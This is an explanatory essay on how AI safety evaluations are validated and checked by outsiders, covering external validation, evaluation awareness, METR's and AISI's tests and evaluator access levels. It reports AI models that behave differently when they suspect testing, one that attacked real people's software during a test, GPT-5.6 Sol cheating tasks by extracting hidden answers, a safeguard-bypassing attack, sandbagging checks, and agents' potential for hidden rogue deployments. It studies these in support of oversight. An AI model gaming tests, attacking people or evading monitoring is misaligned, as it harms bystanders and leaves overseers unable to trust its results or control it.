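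*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the analysis. It examined 31,951 stays in a Boston-area hospital network, using the second version of the sepsis model without local retraining. The AUC was 0.86 when each stay was judged by the patient's highest relevant score. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when every prediction was judged separately, which is closer to what a clinician experiences.

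Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters without showing the scores to clinicians. Under three standard definitions of sepsis, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure is probably higher because two-thirds of the encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and most of those patients are easy to rank below the seriously ill.

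### Why one validation is never enough

The sepsis model is not unusual. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for heart and circulatory disease, in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 on the original data to 0.64 on new data. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike than the original ones, which made them harder to rank.

They also describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-ray images. On held-back images from the same hospitals, its AUC was 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, weight and other traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched hospital details such as scanner type, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently relied on clues about the patient and the hospital rather than on the bone. A random split of the images couldn't reveal this because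 the same clues were present in both parts.

Accuracy also changes over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, overestimated them throughout a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011. By the end, it predicted a death rate of 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so monitoring the AUC alone would not have revealed the problem.

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody can call a prediction model "validated" once and for all, because patients, measurements and medical practice all vary. A study shows how the model performed in one place at one time. They recommend testing in many places, repeating the tests and reporting how much the results vary.

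### Two questions for a general-purpose model

A sepsis model predicts one condition, and hospitals can later determine from their records which patients had it. General-purpose AI models are used for many tasks, and a score of 24 out of 200 (12%) does not predict any recorded event. Testers have to answer two separate questions to validate the claim that a model is safe to release because it scored 12%.

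External validation tests whether a result holds for other tasks, users and conditions. A model might solve 12% of its developer's tasks but 30% of those another specialist writes. It might also do much better with a persistent user who points out its mistakes.

A test has criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome outside the test. Suppose the model solves 12% of any set of such tasks, whoever writes them. The result then holds for new tasks, but if the tasks are all trivia, as in the audit example, the score still predicts little about harm.

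### New tasks

The easiest way to answer the first question is to give the model tasks it can't have seen, either taken from a set the testers kept private or written for the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model trained on a benchmark's contents, or even its format, may score higher than it would on unseen material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave this kind of contamination as a reason to abandon a programming benchmark that OpenAI had published 18 months earlier.

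Contamination in a test for a dangerous skill makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. It is worse for the model to look safer than it is. This could happen if a developer trained the model to refuse or fail questions like those in the developer's own test, but left the skill intact for a user who asks in another way.

Suppose outsiders write 100 new tasks and the model solves 22 of them. That is 10 points above the developer's 12%, and the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new tasks may be easier. The testers can check by giving both sets to human specialists, or to an older model that had seen neither. If the specialists or the older model score about the same on both sets, the new tasks are probably not easier, and the developer's 12% was probably too low.

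### Field trials and controlled studies

In a field trial, researchers record what happens when people use the model for their own work under ordinary conditions. The trial therefore includes vague requests, missing information and users who give up early. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines advice from Singapore's institute on bringing tests closer to these conditions. Testers should examine the whole system that people use, in a realistic environment, and measure both the result and how the system reaches it.

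Dutta and colleagues' silent run of the sepsis model was a safe kind of field trial, because the software processed real patients' data but nobody acted on its output. This method suits a system that gives advice, but it works less well for an AI agent, because each of the agent's actions changes the situation it faces next.

A controlled study shows what people would have achieved without the model, which field trials rarely do. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or with only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how many in each group succeed. For dangerous skills, this is called a human uplift study, and the volunteers do a harmless task that needs similar skills.

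These studies need many people. Suppose a study has 50 volunteers in each group, and 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it. The 15-point difference is only about twice its standard error, so the study can barely detect that the model more than doubled the success rate. A smaller study that finds "no significant uplift" is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Comparing scores with later outcomes

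To test directly whether scores predict an outcome that matters, researchers record that outcome for several models and check whether the higher-scoring models produce more of it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses this approach to examine whether models that rank high on tests of common sense also rank high on more realistic tasks that call for similar reasoning. It also tests whether the scores improve predictions beyond what a measure of general ability already provides, a property called incremental validity.

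Comparing how models rank by test score and by outcome requires more than a few models. Even if scores and outcomes were unrelated, the two rankings of four models would match exactly one time in 24.

### What benchmark makers have checked

Most benchmark makers have not gone this far. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmark articles, drawn from 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The researchers narrowed these down by keyword and with an AI model, and 29 experts then read the remaining papers and answered set questions about each benchmark.

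Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. The standard was low, since it counted articles whose authors merely suggested that their design better captured what users want. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

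It was also unclear what many benchmarks were meant to measure. About 78% of the articles defined this, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". The choice of tasks can distort results too. The AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model handles large numbers.

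These percentages are approximate. A second expert checked 46 of the articles, and the two experts agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review covers published academic benchmarks but not the private tests developers use for dangerous skills, which may be better or worse.

### Test scores and real work

In programming, researchers can compare a test score with a decision professionals routinely make. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and runs automated tests on the code it writes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of such projects judged whether they would accept the code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes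 industry test would get rejected*.

Maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the automated tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. If that rate held across all tasks, a model that scored 60% would produce acceptable code for only about 30% of them.

The models had no chance to revise their code after criticism, as a human programmer would, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of better work. The models tested dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current models are much stronger. The finding is better evidence about the test than about today's models, since a project may reject code that passes the automated tests.

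In this case, the benchmark overstated how useful the models were. A test of a dangerous skill can easily understate what a model can do, for instance by allowing only one attempt when a determined user would report errors and ask the model to try again.

Newer benchmarks that imitate paid work more closely don't necessarily measure something new. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard, four of them designed to represent professional work or tasks with many steps. Across the 96 model configurations with a full set of scores, the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79. In a statistical analysis, Zhu found one dominant factor, roughly a general ability to do well on tests, and the four work benchmarks did not form a separate group.

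Zhu then tried to predict each work benchmark from the other 11. Using several factors gave slightly better predictions than using one, so the scores contain some information beyond general ability. But the same was true of the academic benchmarks, and the advantage reversed with a different family of statistical methods. The study contains no data on actual workplaces, but it shows that a high correlation between two benchmarks is weak evidence that they measure the same specific skill, because scores on almost all benchmarks rise together. The evidence is weak for the same reason when a developer defends a test of a dangerous skill by citing its correlation with another such test.

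*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a position paper, argues that people rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent. One concern is that evaluators mistake performance with AI help for lasting ability. For example, students who solve more problems with a chatbot may not solve more on their own a month later, and finding out would require testing them again without it.

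### Models that suspect a test

A sepsis model calculates its score the same way whether or not researchers are studying it, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. New tasks don't solve this problem, because the model may detect that those are tests too.

cheema separates two properties of a model. *Evaluation awareness* is its ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation invariance* is how far its behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes this. A fully aware model would still give valid results if its behaviour never changed, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask for that consistency.

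AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic published a figure of 43% for the same model, but counted only cases in which the suspicion shaped a substantive choice.

Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If the tests represent real use, its rate of bad behaviour there is very probably below 0.3%. But if the model identified 96% of the scenarios as possible tests, that may have changed its behaviour in them. The remaining 40 clean results alone are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. Excluding the other 960 is too strict if identifying them as possible tests had no effect on behaviour. Testers can check for an effect by running the same scenario with and without the features that give the test away and comparing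 the results.

Bad behaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested deserves more weight. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test, by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

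A developer can't dismiss a bad result just because the model wrote that the situation was fake, since the model may reach the same conclusion about a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

### Risks whose outcome nobody can wait for

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. Medical researchers can reach that number by waiting until enough patients fall ill. But even one AI-assisted pandemic or one model escaping its developer's control would be unacceptable, and no field trial could ethically produce either.

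A clean record in public use is only weak evidence of safety. If catastrophes happened at a constant rate, six months without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every two months. The record also starts again with each more capable model, and safeguards make it harder to interpret. Van Calster and colleagues describe this problem in hospitals. If a model's warning leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the prediction looks wrong, and nobody can observe what would have happened without treatment. Similarly, if no attack follows a high score on a weapons test, the test may have exaggerated the danger, or the model's filters may have stopped the attackers.

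Developers instead offer indirect evidence by separately testing steps that could lead to disaster, such as whether a novice can follow laboratory instructions with the model's help, and asking specialists how much each step matters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this kind of support, drawn from expert knowledge and threat models (descriptions of who might cause harm and how), when a benchmark is only conceptually related to the outcome. This makes the link between score and harm explicit, but the link is still a matter of judgement.

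Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the risk of dangerous behaviour by the models themselves. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests make severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from its alignment tests. It also accepts that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. That would weaken the argument from earlier models, which assumes that the next model will resemble the last.

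Researchers can validate some steps in such an argument. An uplift study can show whether the model helps novices with a stand-in task, and a controlled attack can show whether a safeguard works. No one can validate the final step, which is to infer the probability of a catastrophe from these results.

### What outsiders add

A developer can do much of this work itself, including writing new tasks, recruiting volunteers and comparing test results with what happens after release. Epic's own figures for its second sepsis model agreed reasonably well with those of the four health systems.

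A company that validates its own model in five settings can publish only the best result. Van Calster and colleagues raise this concern about journals that require an external validation in every paper on a new model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls such a requirement outdated because it encourages researchers to run a small or unrepresentative test just to satisfy the rule. It adds that a model built on a large, representative sample might not need an immediate external validation. AI developers can seldom rely on that exception, because nobody has a representative sample of everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do.

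Outsiders can also question the developer's definition of success. The Michigan team's most important decision was to reject Epic's definition of sepsis, which Epic had little reason to do itself. In another case from the same guidance, independent researchers tested the Framingham score for heart risk while Britain's health advisory body still recommended it. They found that its risk estimates were systematically inaccurate and that using it at the treatment thresholds of the time brought no net benefit.

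Hospitals could check Epic's model because they had their own patients' records. With general-purpose AI, however, the developer holds most of the records of how people use the model and which requests its filters stopped. Outsiders can write new tasks or run an uplift study with ordinary access to the model, but they usually need the developer's data to compare test scores with what happens in use.

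## Outside checks that combine the four or fit none of them

Outsiders who lack the developer's records can still do an independent evaluation, testing the model with methods they chose themselves. Their work fits none of the four forms because they don't repeat the developer's test, judge its argument or hold the company to stated criteria. Other projects combine several forms, and a reader has to consider each form separately to see which parts of a safety claim it supports.

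### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI published its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, METR (2026) reported on its own test of the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also provided its updated answers to a questionnaire and a guide to running the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

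METR used its own set of software tasks. It compares which tasks a model completes with how long each takes a skilled person, and from this estimates the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

The estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

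| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on OpenAI's own scores from other tests, which OpenAI had shared and METR reviewed but did not reproduce.

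METR's conclusion also differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches its "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is lower than "Critical". If Sol had passed "High" but not "Critical", METR would have been right and OpenAI wrong. A reader who sees only that METR tested the model and found it below a threshold could easily mistake this for confirmation of OpenAI's claim.

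### Why a different test adds evidence

In the 12% example, an outside team might ignore the developer's 200 tasks and give the model a long, realistic project in the same dangerous field. If the model fails, the team has new evidence that release is safe. But it has learned almost nothing about whether 24 of 200 was the right count, and the 20% limit can't be applied to the project's result. To validate the developer's result externally, the team would have to test whether the 12% holds on new tasks of the same kind.

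Adding a different test helps because it is less likely to share the first test's flaws. If each test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous skill and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. The real figure would be higher because some problems affect both tests. For instance, a model might deliberately fail anything that looks like a test of dangerous skills.

Independent evaluation also needs less help from the developer than reproduction does. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), without either company's involvement. METR didn't need their prompts or grading software because it used its own.

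### What makes an outsider's test valid

Outside testers who are free to choose their method can choose a bad one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises them to decide first which of three kinds of claim they want to support, because each needs a different set-up.

- *Capability*: the model can do a certain kind of task. Testers should use the strongest credible set-up, including the tools and budget a capable user would have.
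- *Comparison*: one model outperforms another. Testers should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use the same harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance.
- *Safeguards*: the protections withstand a certain kind of attacker. Testers should mount the strongest credible attack such a person could afford.

The right set-up can depend on the claim being tested. A standard harness makes a comparison fair, but it may lack features that a particular model needs to do its best. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important details available.

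The budget matters just as much. OpenAI cites hacking tests by the UK's AISI in which a tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget tried. In such cases, OpenAI advises testers to call the score a lower bound. If the score in the 12% example were still rising with budget, it would show only that the model can solve at least 12% of the tasks, which wouldn't support the developer's conclusion that it can solve fewer than 20%.

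OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, an attacker who can recognise success would pay about $400 on average to get one, even though a 5% success rate may look harmless.

Testers should then look for effects that distort the score. Cheating and leaked answers raise it, refusals and sandbagging lower it, and faulty tasks can do either. In its test of the earlier GPT-5.4, METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and METR discounted the successes that came from cheating.

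A check for sandbagging can be hard to interpret. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered nearly every question correctly, so there was little sign of deliberate underperformance. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to answer honestly even if it would otherwise underperform.

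OpenAI has an obvious interest in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to run at least a baseline test through its own product, Codex. But most of its advice would make a model look more capable and therefore more dangerous, so it doesn't seem to be an attempt to get easier safety tests. A larger problem is that the guidance leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. METR's report on Sol does well by the guidance's standards, since METR gave all three estimates and explained how much they depended on the way it treated cheating.

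### Tests by a government institute

AISI is part of a government and has its own testers, but it often works with material that a developer supplies. For a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious requests about hacking. AISI's specialists found one attack that got the model to produce forbidden content across those requests, including in multi-step tasks.

This is independent evaluation of the safeguards, and it gives evidence about whether they hold up in real use. One successful attack disproves a claim that the safeguards stop expert attackers. If AISI had found no successful attack, that would have shown only that these specialists failed within their budget.

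An outsider's figure can also differ from the developer's without contradicting it. AISI and Anthropic reported different rates, 96% and 43%, for how often Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested. They counted different things, so the gap isn't evidence that either made an error.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

External review and audit normally start from a developer's claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. METR avoided this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) by choosing its own question. It asked whether AI agents working inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or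 permission.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Between 16 February and 16 March, each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists further evidence, such as incidents that companies reported privately and eight open-ended challenges for the agents. In a separate project started by an Anthropic employee, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring of AI agents.

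METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The *Frontier Risk Report* combines several forms of check. METR's tests are independent evaluation. The report's use of internal information and its focus on whole companies resemble an audit, but METR stated no pass-or-fail criteria and assigned no assurance level. METR's own term, "risk assessment", is the most accurate label. The report provides evidence about whether internal use of AI was safe at the time and, to some extent, whether the companies' practices matched their descriptions, but it doesn't confirm any score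 in a system card.

### What the four companies could and could not control

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. A month later, METR did need OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

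METR acknowledges that the arrangement was not designed for robust accountability. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without any public notice. If, for example, six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the public report would still have named four participants, and readers could not have known that two others had taken part. METR doesn't suggest that this happened.

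Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers must rely on that judgement too. METR depends on good relations with the companies and says this affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Its conclusion therefore describes the four companies as a group, and readers can't tell from it which company's agents posed the greatest risk.

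METR considers periodic assessments of a company more promising than tests of a single model at release. Its experience with Sol supports this. Sol openly misbehaved, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems too. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, it might be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems, so ordinary pre-release testing can't do it.

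### A second exercise, at one company

METR planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its website lists a second one, dated August to October, which appears to be its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

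The successor is narrower than the *Frontier Risk Report*. It covers one company instead of four, and research speed instead of rogue deployments. Its terms were better for readers in one respect, because although Anthropic could redact any non-public information, METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR also published a review of Anthropic's own risk report from the same project. In the review, METR assesses Anthropic's reasoning, while in the study it gives its own answer to a question about the company. METR did the study's analysis, but Anthropic's systems produced most of the data, so the interpretation is more independent than the data. An error in Anthropic's records could affect both the study and the review.

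METR's tests of individual models show why it needed such records. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Trying the model on difficult tasks can help answer the first question, but no test of the model can answer the second, which is about the company's recent history.

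Claude Mythos 5.2 went through both kinds of check. In September, METR used remote access, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher to judge that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. When METR published this judgment in November, it directed readers to the larger study for METR's broader view, because that study drew on much more internal information.

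More checks of this mixed kind are likely. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

### Specialists who try the model

The expert probing that OpenAI commissions doesn't exactly match any of the four forms. For both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only version, so refusals didn't hide what the model could do. The specialists noted where it gave real help with individual steps and where it only summarised. OpenAI included the findings in its overall assessment before releasing each product.

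OpenAI distinguishes expert probing from red teaming, which tests particular safeguards. Expert probing mainly checks whether the developer's test measures the dangerous skill. If the model in the 12% example failed most of the 200 tasks but guided a specialist through an entire procedure, the tasks would clearly be missing part of that skill. The scenarios are also new, so expert probing is partly external validation.

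But the results are specialists' opinions, and OpenAI wanted to know how far the model could bring a motivated novice towards competent work. A specialist can only imagine being a novice, and may fill the gaps in a vague answer without noticing and overrate the help a beginner would get, or dismiss a basic explanation that a beginner badly needs. A controlled study with actual novices would measure the effect, though it takes far more time and people.

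Expert probing is closest to external review, but the experts judge the model's answers rather than the developer's report. OpenAI also wrote the survey and decided how much weight to give the experts' responses. "Outside experts assessed the model" may therefore be true even if none of them saw the safety argument that used their scores.

### Meta's Muse Wonder on someone else's index

On 12 October 2026, Meta introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and claimed leading results on agent tasks in its announcement, *Muse Wonder*. In November, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index, in an article on Meta's cheaper Muse Ember. The firm gives Anthropic's model 65 on its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. These scores do not necessarily refute Meta's claim.

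However, Artificial Analysis had not rerun Meta's tests. Its index covers general ability, while Meta's claim was about agent tasks. It also scored Muse Wonder, not the Full version. The date matters too, because a claim to lead the field applies to the models available when the company made it.

An overall score can also hide a lead in one area. Suppose an index is the average of four equally weighted parts, one of them agent tasks. A model that scores 68 on agent tasks and 36 on each of the other parts gets 44 overall. A rival that scores 65 on all four gets 65 overall, yet it is behind on agent tasks.

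The 21-point gap is still some reason for doubt. Zhu's study of 12 benchmarks found that models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, so a model far behind on a broad index is less likely to lead on agent tasks. Checking the claim itself would require reproduction, which means running the same version of Muse Wonder on Meta's tests with Meta's settings. Testing Muse Wonder and its rivals on new agent tasks under equal conditions would show whether the lead extends beyond the tests Meta chose. Artificial Analysis independently evaluated a different question, and its result may be more useful to a customer who wants one model for many purposes.

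### A computer-checked proof

Mathematics offers a much stronger check. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

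OpenAI's proof is in a form that a proof checker can process. This is a program that accepts each step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. Anyone with the proof file can run the checker again, and unlike an AI test, it gives the same answer every time. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether they were honest.

External reviewers still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. The exact wording matters here because of the outside force. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force, as Terence Tao described that month on his blog. Both results are correct, but they are different theorems, and checking the proofs doesn't show which one a headline refers to.

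The checker also can't show how OpenAI's agents found their proof. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

This dispute doesn't affect the theorem, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what AI can do, because finding a new method is much harder than completing a proof once someone has supplied the main idea. If the idea did reach the agents from outside, the result would overstate their ability to discover new methods, much as leaked answers inflate a benchmark score. An outsider would need dated drafts, the agents' instructions and logs, and records of the training data to settle the question. Checking that evidence against a stated criterion, such as that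 neither the staff nor the model had access to the unpublished method, would be an audit.

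## Who is qualified, by competence, access and independence

To settle the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, an investigator would have to understand the mathematics, see the agents' logs and have no stake in the outcome. Every outside check requires competence, access and independence, but the kind and amount of each depend on the form of the check.

### Competence

External reviewers need to know the subject and be able to find the weaknesses in an argument, and often no one person can do both. In the 12% example, a specialist in the dangerous field might see at once that the 200 tasks are trivia, while someone used to assessing risk might be the first to ask why the limit is 20%.

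Reproducing a result mostly takes engineering skill. The second team has to set up the model, tools and grader as the developer did, and notice when something fails without an error message. Readers can often recognise a weak review, but the score from a botched reproduction looks like any other score. If the second team's tools crash on a tenth of the tasks, the score falls, and in a test of a dangerous skill this makes the model look safer than it is. A team can show its competence beforehand by reproducing a well-established score for a public model.

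Auditors need to know which records a developer should have, how to sample them, and how much evidence each level of assurance requires. A good accountant has most of these skills but might not notice that a test log leaves out the computing budget. Because a single organisation may lack the necessary range of skills, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia. The lead auditor must then sign a conclusion based partly on work it cannot fully judge.

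External validation requires skill in designing studies and handling data from real use. The Michigan team that tested Epic's sepsis model had to decide what counted as sepsis, which is as much a medical question as a statistical one. An engineer skilled at rerunning benchmarks may never have run a trial with volunteers.

AI developers want to hire many of the people who are competent to review their work. According to METR's *Careers* page, its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs". A reviewing organisation that can't match those salaries will have trouble keeping staff who can find faults in a leading developer's work.

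### Grades of access

A competent outsider with too little access can produce a false negative by failing to find a dangerous ability that a model has. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time, and divides access to the model into four grades.

| Access to the model | What outsiders can do | What they can still miss |
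|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the released model as customers do, with its filters and usage limits | Skills behind refusals and filters; any danger before release |
| Black-box | Query the model before release and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning or in a helpful-only version | Skills that appear only with prompts nobody tried; backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a secret trigger |
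| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next token, and train the model further | Abilities that neither the visible values nor further training reveal |
| White-box | Also see and change all internal values and control how further training works | Whatever current methods of studying a model's internals cannot detect |

Rare behaviour shows the difference between black-box and grey-box access. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times and reads the answers has a 90% chance of never seeing it, although a service that received a million such requests a day would produce it about 100 times daily. A tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

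Further training on suitable examples can bring out a skill that a model has learned not to use. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, lists things that black-box tests cannot reliably detect, including suppressed abilities, dangerous knowledge that a developer tried but failed to remove, and covert mechanisms.

Information can be just as limited. At the lowest level of access, the developer answers yes or no to questions about its own tests, as when OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the highest level, outsiders receive full internal reports and transcripts. If the grader in the 12% example had wrongly rejected 16 correct answers, transcripts could reveal the error, whereas a developer unaware of it could honestly say that its results agreed with everyone else's.

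Time also limits what outsiders can do. External testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests, so they find only obvious problems.

The paper combines all this into three Access Levels, which describe what an outsider receives. AL1 means black-box access and little information, AL2 means grey-box access and substantial information, and AL3 means white-box access and comprehensive information. These are easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues, which rate how much confidence a conclusion warrants.

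Even AL1 includes at least 20 business days, the period that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most model evaluations. METR had half that time, ten working days, with Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought that developers could clearly provide AL2, and found no case of an outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model. They relied on public information, so some developers may have given more access privately. Some access has grown since then. METR analysed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, and Apollo Research's team is due to spend four months at OpenAI.

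### Which access each form needs

More access to the model does not help with every check. An auditor would need the company's records to tell when the developer set its 20% limit, even with white-box access to every model. External reviewers may not need the model at all if they receive the full evidence behind the developer's argument.

A reproduction team that has the prompts and grader often needs only black-box access, but the developer must keep the tested version available after replacing it. For external validation, records of how people use the model may matter more than deeper access to the model itself.

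Developers have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct part of the model. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, weighs types of access against security risks like these. Google supported the project, though the views are not necessarily Google's.

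*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running the model on secure hardware and giving evaluators selected signals from inside it, but never the raw parameters. A controlled exit would limit how much information they could take away. This could make a developer more willing to grant deep access, but it would not help evaluators get interviews or decision records.

Outsiders can also earn access by protecting what they see. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation generate or read its answers. As a further precaution, employees may comment on AI companies using only public information and should avoid sweeping judgements except in official communications. The public therefore loses the informal opinions of some of the best-informed people outside the companies.

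### The AEF-1 standard

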